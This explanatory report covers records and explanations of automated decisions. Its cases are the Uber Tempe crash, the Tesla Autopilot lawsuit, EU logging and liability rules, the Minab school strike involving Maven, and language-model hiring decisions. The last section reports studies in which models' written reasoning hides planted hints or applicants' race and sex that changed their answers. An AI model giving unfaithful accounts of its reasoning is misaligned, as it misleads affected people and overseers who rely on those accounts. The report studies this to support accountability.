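A camera facing the operator showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the driving system's tablet, but its log showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

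The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding. In the forward-facing video, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the crash, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the visibility much better than in the video. A police officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Anyone who had only the video might have concluded that no driver could have stopped.

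Investigators needed interviews and company documents, not just logs, to learn why Uber relied so heavily on one person's attention. Uber had put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It had no safety division. Its cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Managers could watch video of the operators but rarely did. Uber couldn't document how often, because it kept records only of checks that found a violation.

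The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It recommended that Arizona review companies' safety plans before allowing tests, which the state had not done for cars with an operator on board.

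The governor of Arizona suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days after the crash. The investigation found failures by the operator, the company and the state, but prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### What an explanation method could have added

The software recorded its intermediate steps, and engineers could say what each step was supposed to do, so investigators explained the crash without needing SHAP, LIME or a saliency map.

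The one question left open was why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Proposals to use explanation methods in accident inquiries make the most sense for questions like this. A saliency map might show that the bicycle's frame influenced the label, and investigators could check this by removing the bicycle from the recorded sensor data and running the classifier again.

A saliency map for one moment could not have revealed the lost tracking history, because the software discarded the history in a later step, after it had produced the label. Investigators who began with such a map might have recommended training the classifier on more pictures of people pushing bicycles, which would have left the fault in place for the next object that was hard to label. It is safer to use the logs to find the step that failed, and then apply an explanation method to that step if its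 workings are still unclear.

### The minimum record

The Tempe investigation suggests six things that an organisation should keep for any automated decision that could seriously affect someone.

| Record | What it showed in Tempe | Equivalent for a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | When the sensors first picked up the woman | The applicant's data as the system received them |
| Model version | Which software was driving, so that others could compare it with later versions | The scoring model in use that day |
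| Settings | The one-second delay and the braking limits | The score needed for approval |
| Intermediate outputs | The changing labels and predicted paths | Partial scores and warnings |
| What the human saw and did | The operator's gaze, the silent tablet and the late steering | What the loan officer saw, changed and approved |
| A means of rerunning the decision | That newer software would have braked in time | Whether correcting one entry changes the result |

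A stored model may depend on other software or on a database that changes daily. To be able to rerun the model, the organisation has to preserve those too or save what they returned. Systems with a random element, such as language models, need further records. If the model is just a short table of points, all six items might fit on a page.

An organisation that keeps a record can alter it or keep it badly. The NTSB compared Uber's speed and movement data with data from Volvo's control modules and found that they agreed. It got the streaming records through the police rather than from Uber or the car's operator. A bank's customer has few independent sources, so it would help if the bank gave each applicant a copy of the input and the result at the time of the decision. Such a copy would have shown CK which credit profile the phone company had used.

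### Reviewable decisions

The minimum record covers one decision, but much of what went wrong in Tempe happened months earlier. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that organisations should keep records of the whole process. The idea comes from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether it was right. A court can do this without understanding how an official's mind works, and Cobbe and colleagues think reviewers can often judge an automated decision without understanding how the model works internally.

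They divide the process into four stages:

- commissioning, which includes defining the problem, assessing the risks and buying components
- model building, from collecting data to testing
- decision-making, which covers deployment, use and consequences
- investigation, including audits and disclosure to outsiders

A log of the Tempe crash would not include the design assumption that people would cross only at crosswalks or the deployment decision to remove the second person from the car.

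Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when people do not record something because they do not realise it matters. Uber's missing record of its video checks may be an example. Cobbe and colleagues insist that organisations record what actually happens, since this often differs from the written procedure. Uber's procedure banned phones and required operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel, but only the video and the streaming records showed what this operator did.

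They advise against recording everything because storage is expensive, too much material can overwhelm reviewers, and records about people can leak or attract police interest. The camera that showed what the operator was doing also filmed this employee throughout her trip. They say a record should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever may demand an account.

This is sensible, but it leaves much to the organisation's judgement, and a company that expects to be sued has a reason to judge that few records are proportionate. Cobbe and colleagues want regulators to help define what reviewability requires in practice. A compulsory minimum record for each decision, with their framework as a guide to everything else, would make it harder for a company to omit records that could be used against it.

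### Missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The NTSB could examine Uber's data as part of an official investigation, but people who sue a carmaker have to get the data from the company they are suing. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report from 快科技, describes how he bent down for his phone and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

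During the lawsuit, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. A forensic expert they had hired recovered the material. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake in thinking the data wasn't there. Whichever account is right, the plaintiffs could use the recording only because they could afford an expert to look for it.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the appeal, asking the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

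The two sides now disagree mainly about what the evidence proves. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough to conclude that defects led to the crash and that the driver had a misleading impression of Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

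Crash data can help answer questions such as whether Autopilot was on and what the car detected, but it can't show what McGee believed about the system. To judge that, a jury needs his testimony and the company's advertising and instructions, much as the NTSB needed Uber's internal documents.

### Logging and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which provides a right to an explanation in Article 86, will also require some records for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use.

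This wording states a purpose and does not list specific items like the six above. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A lender's log might satisfy the article's general wording without including the intermediate outputs or how long an employee looked at the case.

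Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide such systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. An organisation that keeps logs for only six months will often have deleted them before anyone asks for them. Lokken lost his cover in 2022, but the court did not order UnitedHealth to hand over records of how staff worked until 2026. Because the period must be "appropriate", a regulator can and should demand longer retention where disputes typically take years.

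Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Both a crash and a discriminatory welfare model could therefore qualify. The provider must report an incident to the authorities once it has established that its system is linked to the incident, or is reasonably likely to be. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

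The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve what investigators need to rerun the decision. But the provider investigates first, though it has the most to lose, and the article creates no independent body like the NTSB.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the EU adopted a delay on 29 June 2026. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that the amendments exempt machinery from duplicate requirements, leaving it to separate safety rules, and narrow the definition of a safety component. A feature that only assists users will not automatically count as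 high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Cars were already largely outside the Act because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules, so Articles 12 and 73 would not have covered the car in Tempe.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a financial reason to produce their records. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software and AI systems as products, including software used over the internet.

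An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. But once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, provided the order is necessary and proportionate. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains that courts can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents or hearings, and can require the company to present evidence in an understandable form. A court could therefore ask for a readable timeline as well as the raw logs.

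The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The burden of disproving the presumption is then on the company. In a dispute like the one over Tesla's data, withholding a recording would become a serious risk for the company.

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases where proof is excessively difficult for the claimant even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court must presume it. The directive's preamble mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. They would not need a SHAP analysis to win, though a manufacturer might offer one in its defence.

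A court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, so cases where the company never made a record are harder. The directive's preamble partly closes this gap by counting a product's lack of legally required logging among the breaches of safety rules that can lead to a presumption of defect. Postponing Article 12's logging requirement therefore also weakens the directive for AI systems for now.

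The directive doesn't help everyone in the earlier cases, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not a refused loan or discrimination as such. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so most other claims depend on national law.

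EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and several seemed likely to be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June 2026 that ten countries had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted its law. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the government department responsible said it would meet the deadline. Delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Until their country adopts its law, they have to ask its courts to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

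The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after the deadline, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. According to Jones Day, a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, so a manufacturer that updates its software regularly may need a record of each version to know which law applies.

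## The missile strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. US military records still listed it as part of that compound. American planners had prepared their target list using Maven, a software system that includes AI.

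After the Tempe crash, a public agency published a timeline accurate to a fraction of a second. The US military has investigated the Minab strike but has published no findings. Most of what outsiders know about the choice of target comes from anonymous officials.

### The sources and what each could know

The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, which the Los Angeles Times published in September 2026. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The officials knew the evidence but spoke anonymously and could share only part of it, so outsiders cannot check their account against the report. The investigation began in March, and the officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. Soon after Bloomberg's account appeared, the New Indian Express noted that the full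 report was still unpublished, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

A fact-finding mission of independent experts, set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022, published its report on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court requires. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission's report is not legally binding and that the White House and State Department rejected it. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

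Satellite images are the easiest evidence to check, because anyone can buy them. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, they show that at some point between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. They also show that a sports field was added to the asphalt and the walls were painted blue and pink. According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, an image from two months before the strike shows children standing in the schoolyard. An analyst could have seen these details, but the images don't show whether anyone choosing targets looked.

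There is no final count of the dead. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168, a figure that also appears in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a toll of at least 175 from Iranian authorities. The UN mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in this strike and another the same day in the city of Lamerd. Gulf News puts 22 of those at Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. Most of these figures seem to originate with Iranian authorities, and the US has not published its own count.

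### How the school became a target

Bloomberg reported that a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Targeting staff use the main database, which still classified the site as a Guard facility. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the missile coordinates from this outdated data.

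In late February, planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's naval division was a high priority. They entered the Minab site into Maven under the site's old classification, along with other potential targets. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Maven, made by the data company Palantir Technologies, combines more than 150 kinds of input, such as satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, into one picture for commanders. Military Times reports that it can also classify targets, recommend weapons and draw up strike plans, and that it uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

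In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. That is the time for preparing the list, not for reviewing the school, but the reviewers can't have had long either. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and according to The New Indian Express, staff had to assess and approve them in a matter of days. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had about four minutes per target.

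The proposed target then went through further reviews. Such reviews traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout. Several reviews offer much less protection when every reviewer relies on the same record. Suppose five people each have an even chance of spotting a mistake. If they check independently, all five miss it about 3% of the time, but if they only read the same database entry and the mistake is in that entry, they miss it every time.

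The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff might have provided an independent check. These teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up "no strike" lists that include schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because the military had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

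The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that officials told CNN senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets "for expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, people with authority knew that some of the records were unreliable, and the problem was more than a note in a disconnected system.

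The second report, The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, describes the mission's finding that the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources say the building was on the list because of an old classification. Both accounts could be true, but intelligence about a person's presence is a different kind of evidence from a building's listing and would have needed a different check.

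### Who was at fault

Bloomberg's sources blame a combination of things, including the old intelligence, the hurry and the staff cuts. They also think some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

Palantir replies that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. But they added that users often come to understand tools like Maven differently from how the contract describes them.

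After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. Its addition suggests that the check some staff thought they already had was feasible, though it is not an admission that the earlier version was defective.

Other officials, including former ones, blamed people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The school had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Palantir's new function somewhat supports this argument, but nobody has shown publicly that any AI system would have caught this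 error under the same conditions.

The reported error at Minab was in a database entry, and no source has described Maven misreading an image. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which critics sometimes cite, therefore has little bearing on this strike. Pentagon data from 2024 put that accuracy at about 60%, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are a good reason for caution about Maven in general.

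The people who blame AI and the people who blame humans mostly agree that the record was wrong and nobody corrected it, but they disagree about whose job it was to check. Palantir's claim that its software worked as designed and the officials' claim that staff trusted it to do something it did not do may both be true. To settle how much responsibility Palantir bears, an investigator would need to see the training materials and find out what the screens showed about the age of each record and what the company's staff told users. Users may have learned much of this in conversation, since several former senior military officers now work for Palantir, some inside Centcom's headquarters. An investigator should also consider witnesses' motives, since an officer who approved the target has an obvious reason to say that the software should have caught the mistake.

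The UN mission found that the US was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. The warnings CNN described would support that finding, at least for the commanders who received them. An analyst who believed that Maven had checked the data might have been careless without being aware of the risk. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former Centcom intelligence director, told a panel in March that a commander will ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer".

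### What explanation methods could have shown

A hypothetical targeting tool shows what a reviewer could have learned from feature attribution. The tool gives every building 10 points, adds 40 if the database lists it as a Guard naval facility, and recommends any building that reaches 50. The school is listed, so it would score 50. With an unlisted building as the baseline, SHAP would attribute all 40 extra points to the listing. This attribution accurately describes how the tool scored the school, but it would be the same for a real naval barracks with the same listing.

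A careful reviewer could still use the explanation. Since the whole recommendation depends on one database entry, the reviewer would have reason to check when somebody last confirmed it. But the explanation would not make the school stand out, because most of the 1,000 other targets would also be on the list for their military classification. A counterfactual explanation would have the same weakness. The tool would not have recommended the site if the database had listed it as a school, but a reviewer who believed the existing entry would learn nothing from this.

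Investigators could establish more after the event by correcting the record and rerunning the tool. The school's score would fall from 50 to 10, which would show that the old listing was enough to produce the recommendation. Suppose the tool also adds 45 points for a report that a senior commander is present. The school would originally have scored 95, and with the listing corrected it would still score 55 and stay on the list. If the real file contained such a report, a rerun could show how much it mattered compared with the listing.

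Investigators could also run the new version of Maven on the target list as it stood before the war, much as Uber ran later software on the Tempe data. This would show whether the new function flags the school and how many other sites it flags. The number of flagged sites matters because a warning helps only if people act on it. If the function had flagged 400 of 1,000 targets, hurried staff might have approved them anyway.

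Investigators can do both reruns only if the military kept the exact data and software version, which are two items in the minimum record drawn from the Tempe crash. If a language model ranked the targets, they would have to repeat each run several times, because the ranking could vary by chance.

Neither attribution nor a rerun would show what the commanders relied on. As with UnitedHealth's care predictions, investigators need separate evidence for what the software recommended and what people did with the recommendation. A commander might have approved the school as a target because Maven ranked it highly, because an older target file already included it, or because the Guard's navy was a priority whatever the software recommended. Access logs, messages, signed approvals and interviews could help distinguish these explanations. The Pentagon's investigators have interviewed the service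 members involved.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded research on a very similar problem through its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. One of the programme's two test problems concerned an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of the software's recommendations to pass on. The other concerned people who direct autonomous vehicles and robots.

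The programme aimed to make models easier to explain without losing much accuracy. It also aimed to help users understand these models, rely on them when they were right, and doubt them when they were wrong. Eleven research teams tried three approaches: changing neural networks so that they learned features a person could name, building interpretable models, and using post-hoc methods that, like LIME, treat the model as a closed box.

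David Gunning and Matt Turek, who both managed the programme, published a retrospective with two colleagues in 2021. The teams' experiments had involved about 12,700 participants, most of them online and unsupervised. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and explanations that took too much effort to interpret could worsen it. The retrospective found no single method that suited every user.

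It also reported that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. That is more encouraging than the JAMA experiment, in which heat maps gave clinicians little protection from a biased model. The difference may come from the tasks, since the DARPA teams designed many kinds of explanation for many kinds of problem. Both studies mainly tested whether people could notice a model's mistakes. At Minab the software may have processed a false record correctly, and an explanation of its processing would not have shown users that the record was false. Analysts choosing among recommendations would also have needed to know the age and origin of each record, which are facts about the data rather than the model.

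### The promise of traceable AI

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI. One is that AI should be traceable, which means that the relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works in operations. Its methods, data sources and documentation must also be open to audit.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Centcom fell short of the first part. Its staff did not have an appropriate understanding of Maven, because they expected it to flag old intelligence, which its maker says is not its function. A statement on the screen that Maven had not checked the record might have corrected this misunderstanding, but no attribution method would have. The 2019 note raises doubts about the second part, because an auditor who followed the data from Maven back to the main database would have found the old classification and no trace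 of the analyst's correction.

A separate Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to use technology and data sources that staff can audit and explain. The directive probably does not cover planning software whose recommendations people approve before anyone fires a missile.

The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn the traceability principle, but speed has become a higher priority. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. In March, within weeks of the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in military planning and budgets. In the memo, he also pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt Maven by September. The Pentagon therefore committed to using Maven more widely before its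 investigators had established what part the system played at Minab. It is unclear whether anyone checked Maven against the traceability principle first.

### Secrecy

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had helped identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked Hegseth's office about AI's role. The office referred the question to Centcom, which declined to comment because of the investigation. In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week, along with a plan to prevent a repeat. A Pentagon official responded that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

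Secrecy has also limited what people inside the military can learn. CNN's sources said Centcom had "locked down" the interviews and allowed only a few officers to see them, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information. By early July nobody had ordered the full review the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally carry out after such a strike. One source said the review could not take place alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted President Trump and its director lost his job.

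Some secrecy is reasonable in a war, since a target file can reveal how the US gathers intelligence. But the military can tell the people affected a lot without publishing everything. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that the Army briefed at least three of the families in mid-November, one of them for about three hours. The Army has not published its report on that attack either, but CBS News reviewed a heavily redacted copy of nearly 400 pages. Several relatives were still frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability.

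In November, a court in Tehran heard a claim by families from Minab against the US government. *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*, a report by the Iranian outlet Tehran Times, describes enrolment records, satellite images and missile debris among the evidence. On AI, an expert told the court that a Pentagon official had acknowledged using Maven in the war. The testimony does not show what Maven did with the school's record. The American defendants did not appear, and the court has no practical way to make them produce their files.

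Members of Congress are better placed, because the armed services committees can examine classified material in private. This would resemble the procedure that the CJEU required for trade secrets in CK's case. The committees could then tell the public what classification Maven displayed and how old it was, whether anyone preparing the target could have seen the 2019 note, whether the file placed a commander at the site, and who gave the final approval. Except for the one about the commander, these answers seem unlikely to expose an intelligence source.

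## When a language model makes the decision and explains it

Maven, the software that American planners used before the Minab strike, reportedly relies on a language model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. Employers also use language models to screen job applicants. An employer can give the model a CV and a job description and ask whether to interview the applicant and why. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, note that LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, have deployed such systems.

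A credit-scoring model needs a separate method such as SHAP to explain its output, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation of its own decision. But it generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model made the decision. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought. This reasoning can affect the decision because the model chooses each token based on all the preceding text. But the input, such as a job applicant's CV, can also affect the decision directly, and the written reasoning may omit that influence.

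### Planting a hint

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a test of whether written reasoning is faithful. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably made the difference, and faithful reasoning would mention it. The score is a simple fraction:

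faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning credits the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Young (2026) summarises the results in *Lie to Me*. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete. After further training in another part of the study, a model exploited hints more often but mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

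Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. An employer therefore cannot assume that one model's reasoning is as faithful as another's.

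The rate also depended on the hint. Across all 12 models, the reasoning mentioned a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that where and how a prompt states such a preference also matters. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on logic puzzles mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that reliably mentions one kind of influence may therefore leave out another.

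A keyword search of Young's data found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but final answers are also much shorter and omit most things. A rejected applicant would normally receive the final answer. An organisation that saves only that text loses the more informative part, though some models do not expose their reasoning at all.

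These percentages are approximate because they depend on judging whether a passage credits the hint or only repeats it. Three automated methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's suggestion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, although differences in judging alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 39.7% and 89.9%.

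Experiments that plant hints in exam questions may not show how a model behaves when an employer uses it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary prompts and looked for contradictions instead. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether applicant A is better qualified than applicant B, and yes again when asked whether B is better qualified than A. If it gives a different argument for each answer, at least one of those arguments cannot be the real basis for its answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

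### The same CV with a different name

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out identical CVs under different names. Karvonen and Marks ran this test on language models, using about 110 real CVs from information technology. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant and asked the models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

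In a bare prompt, the instruction nearly eliminated the gaps. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the description of company culture on Meta's careers page. The table shows how the racial gap in interview rates changed for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude.

| Content of the prompt | Form of the answer | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | Yes or no | Close to zero |
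| Meta's description added | Yes or no | 6 to 9 percentage points |
| Meta's description added | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| Meta's description, and "only accept candidates in the top 10%" | Reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returns |

Across all the models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size without Meta's phrases about diversity, which the researchers had suspected were the cause.

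They then checked the models' stated reasons wherever the gap was statistically significant. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or sex. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering and had a gap of 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

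Stated reasons can mislead even when they are true. The stated reason for rejecting one version of a CV might be that the applicant has never managed a team, while the stated reason for accepting the other might be that the applicant has strong technical skills. Both could be true of the same CV, so an applicant who checked the reason against the CV would find nothing wrong with it.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, as in a hard calculation. Screening a CV is different, since almost any CV supports a respectable argument for or against the candidate. This seems plausible, and it is a problem for anyone contesting a hiring or credit decision, because those decisions are mostly like CV screening.

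Newer models show the same problem on a smaller scale. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search for influences that models leave out of their reasoning in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. The method generates a list of characteristics that might matter, changes them in the applications, and flags any that shift the decisions without appearing in the reasoning. It found effects of 3 to 5%. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most transparent model, and its reasoning often discussed demographic details that the other models' reasoning left out. Including these details gives the applicant something to contest, although it does not make the decision fair.

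Bias can be less consistent in direction than Karvonen and Marks found. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), when only the name on a CV changed, a model was more likely to hire women than men and to rate them as more qualified, but it recommended lower pay for them. An investigator who compared only the hiring decisions would have missed the disadvantage in pay.

### How many reruns are enough?

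A test that reruns the decision with only the name changed doesn't depend on the written reason. But a language model can accept a CV on one run and reject it on the next, whereas Rotterdam's decision trees always gave the same score for the same record. The language model's decision can change because it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities.

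Suppose an investigator runs each of two versions of a CV 100 times. The model approves version A 62 times and version B, which differs only in the name, 48 times. The difference is 14 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much chance alone would typically move it, is:

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.48 × 0.52/100) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.3 to 27.7 points. It barely excludes zero, so the test is weak evidence that the name matters, and the effect could be trivial or very large. With 1,000 runs per version and the same approval rates, the interval would narrow to between 9.7 and 18.3 points. An investigator who tests 20 characteristics should expect about one to cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, even if none matters.

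If the true approval rates are 62% and 48%, running each version once would produce different decisions about half the time, but so would running version B twice. A single changed decision is therefore poor evidence that the name caused the change, and some of the 63 changes in Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions could have been chance. The gap in interview rates across many CVs is much stronger evidence.

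Randomness also limits what an applicant can learn. Someone who sent in version B and was refused may ask whether the other name would have led to an interview. If the measured rates are exact, the model refuses version B 52 times in 100 and version A 38 times. The name then accounts for 14 of the 52 refusals, or about 27%, but rerunning the model cannot show whether this applicant's refusal was one of them.

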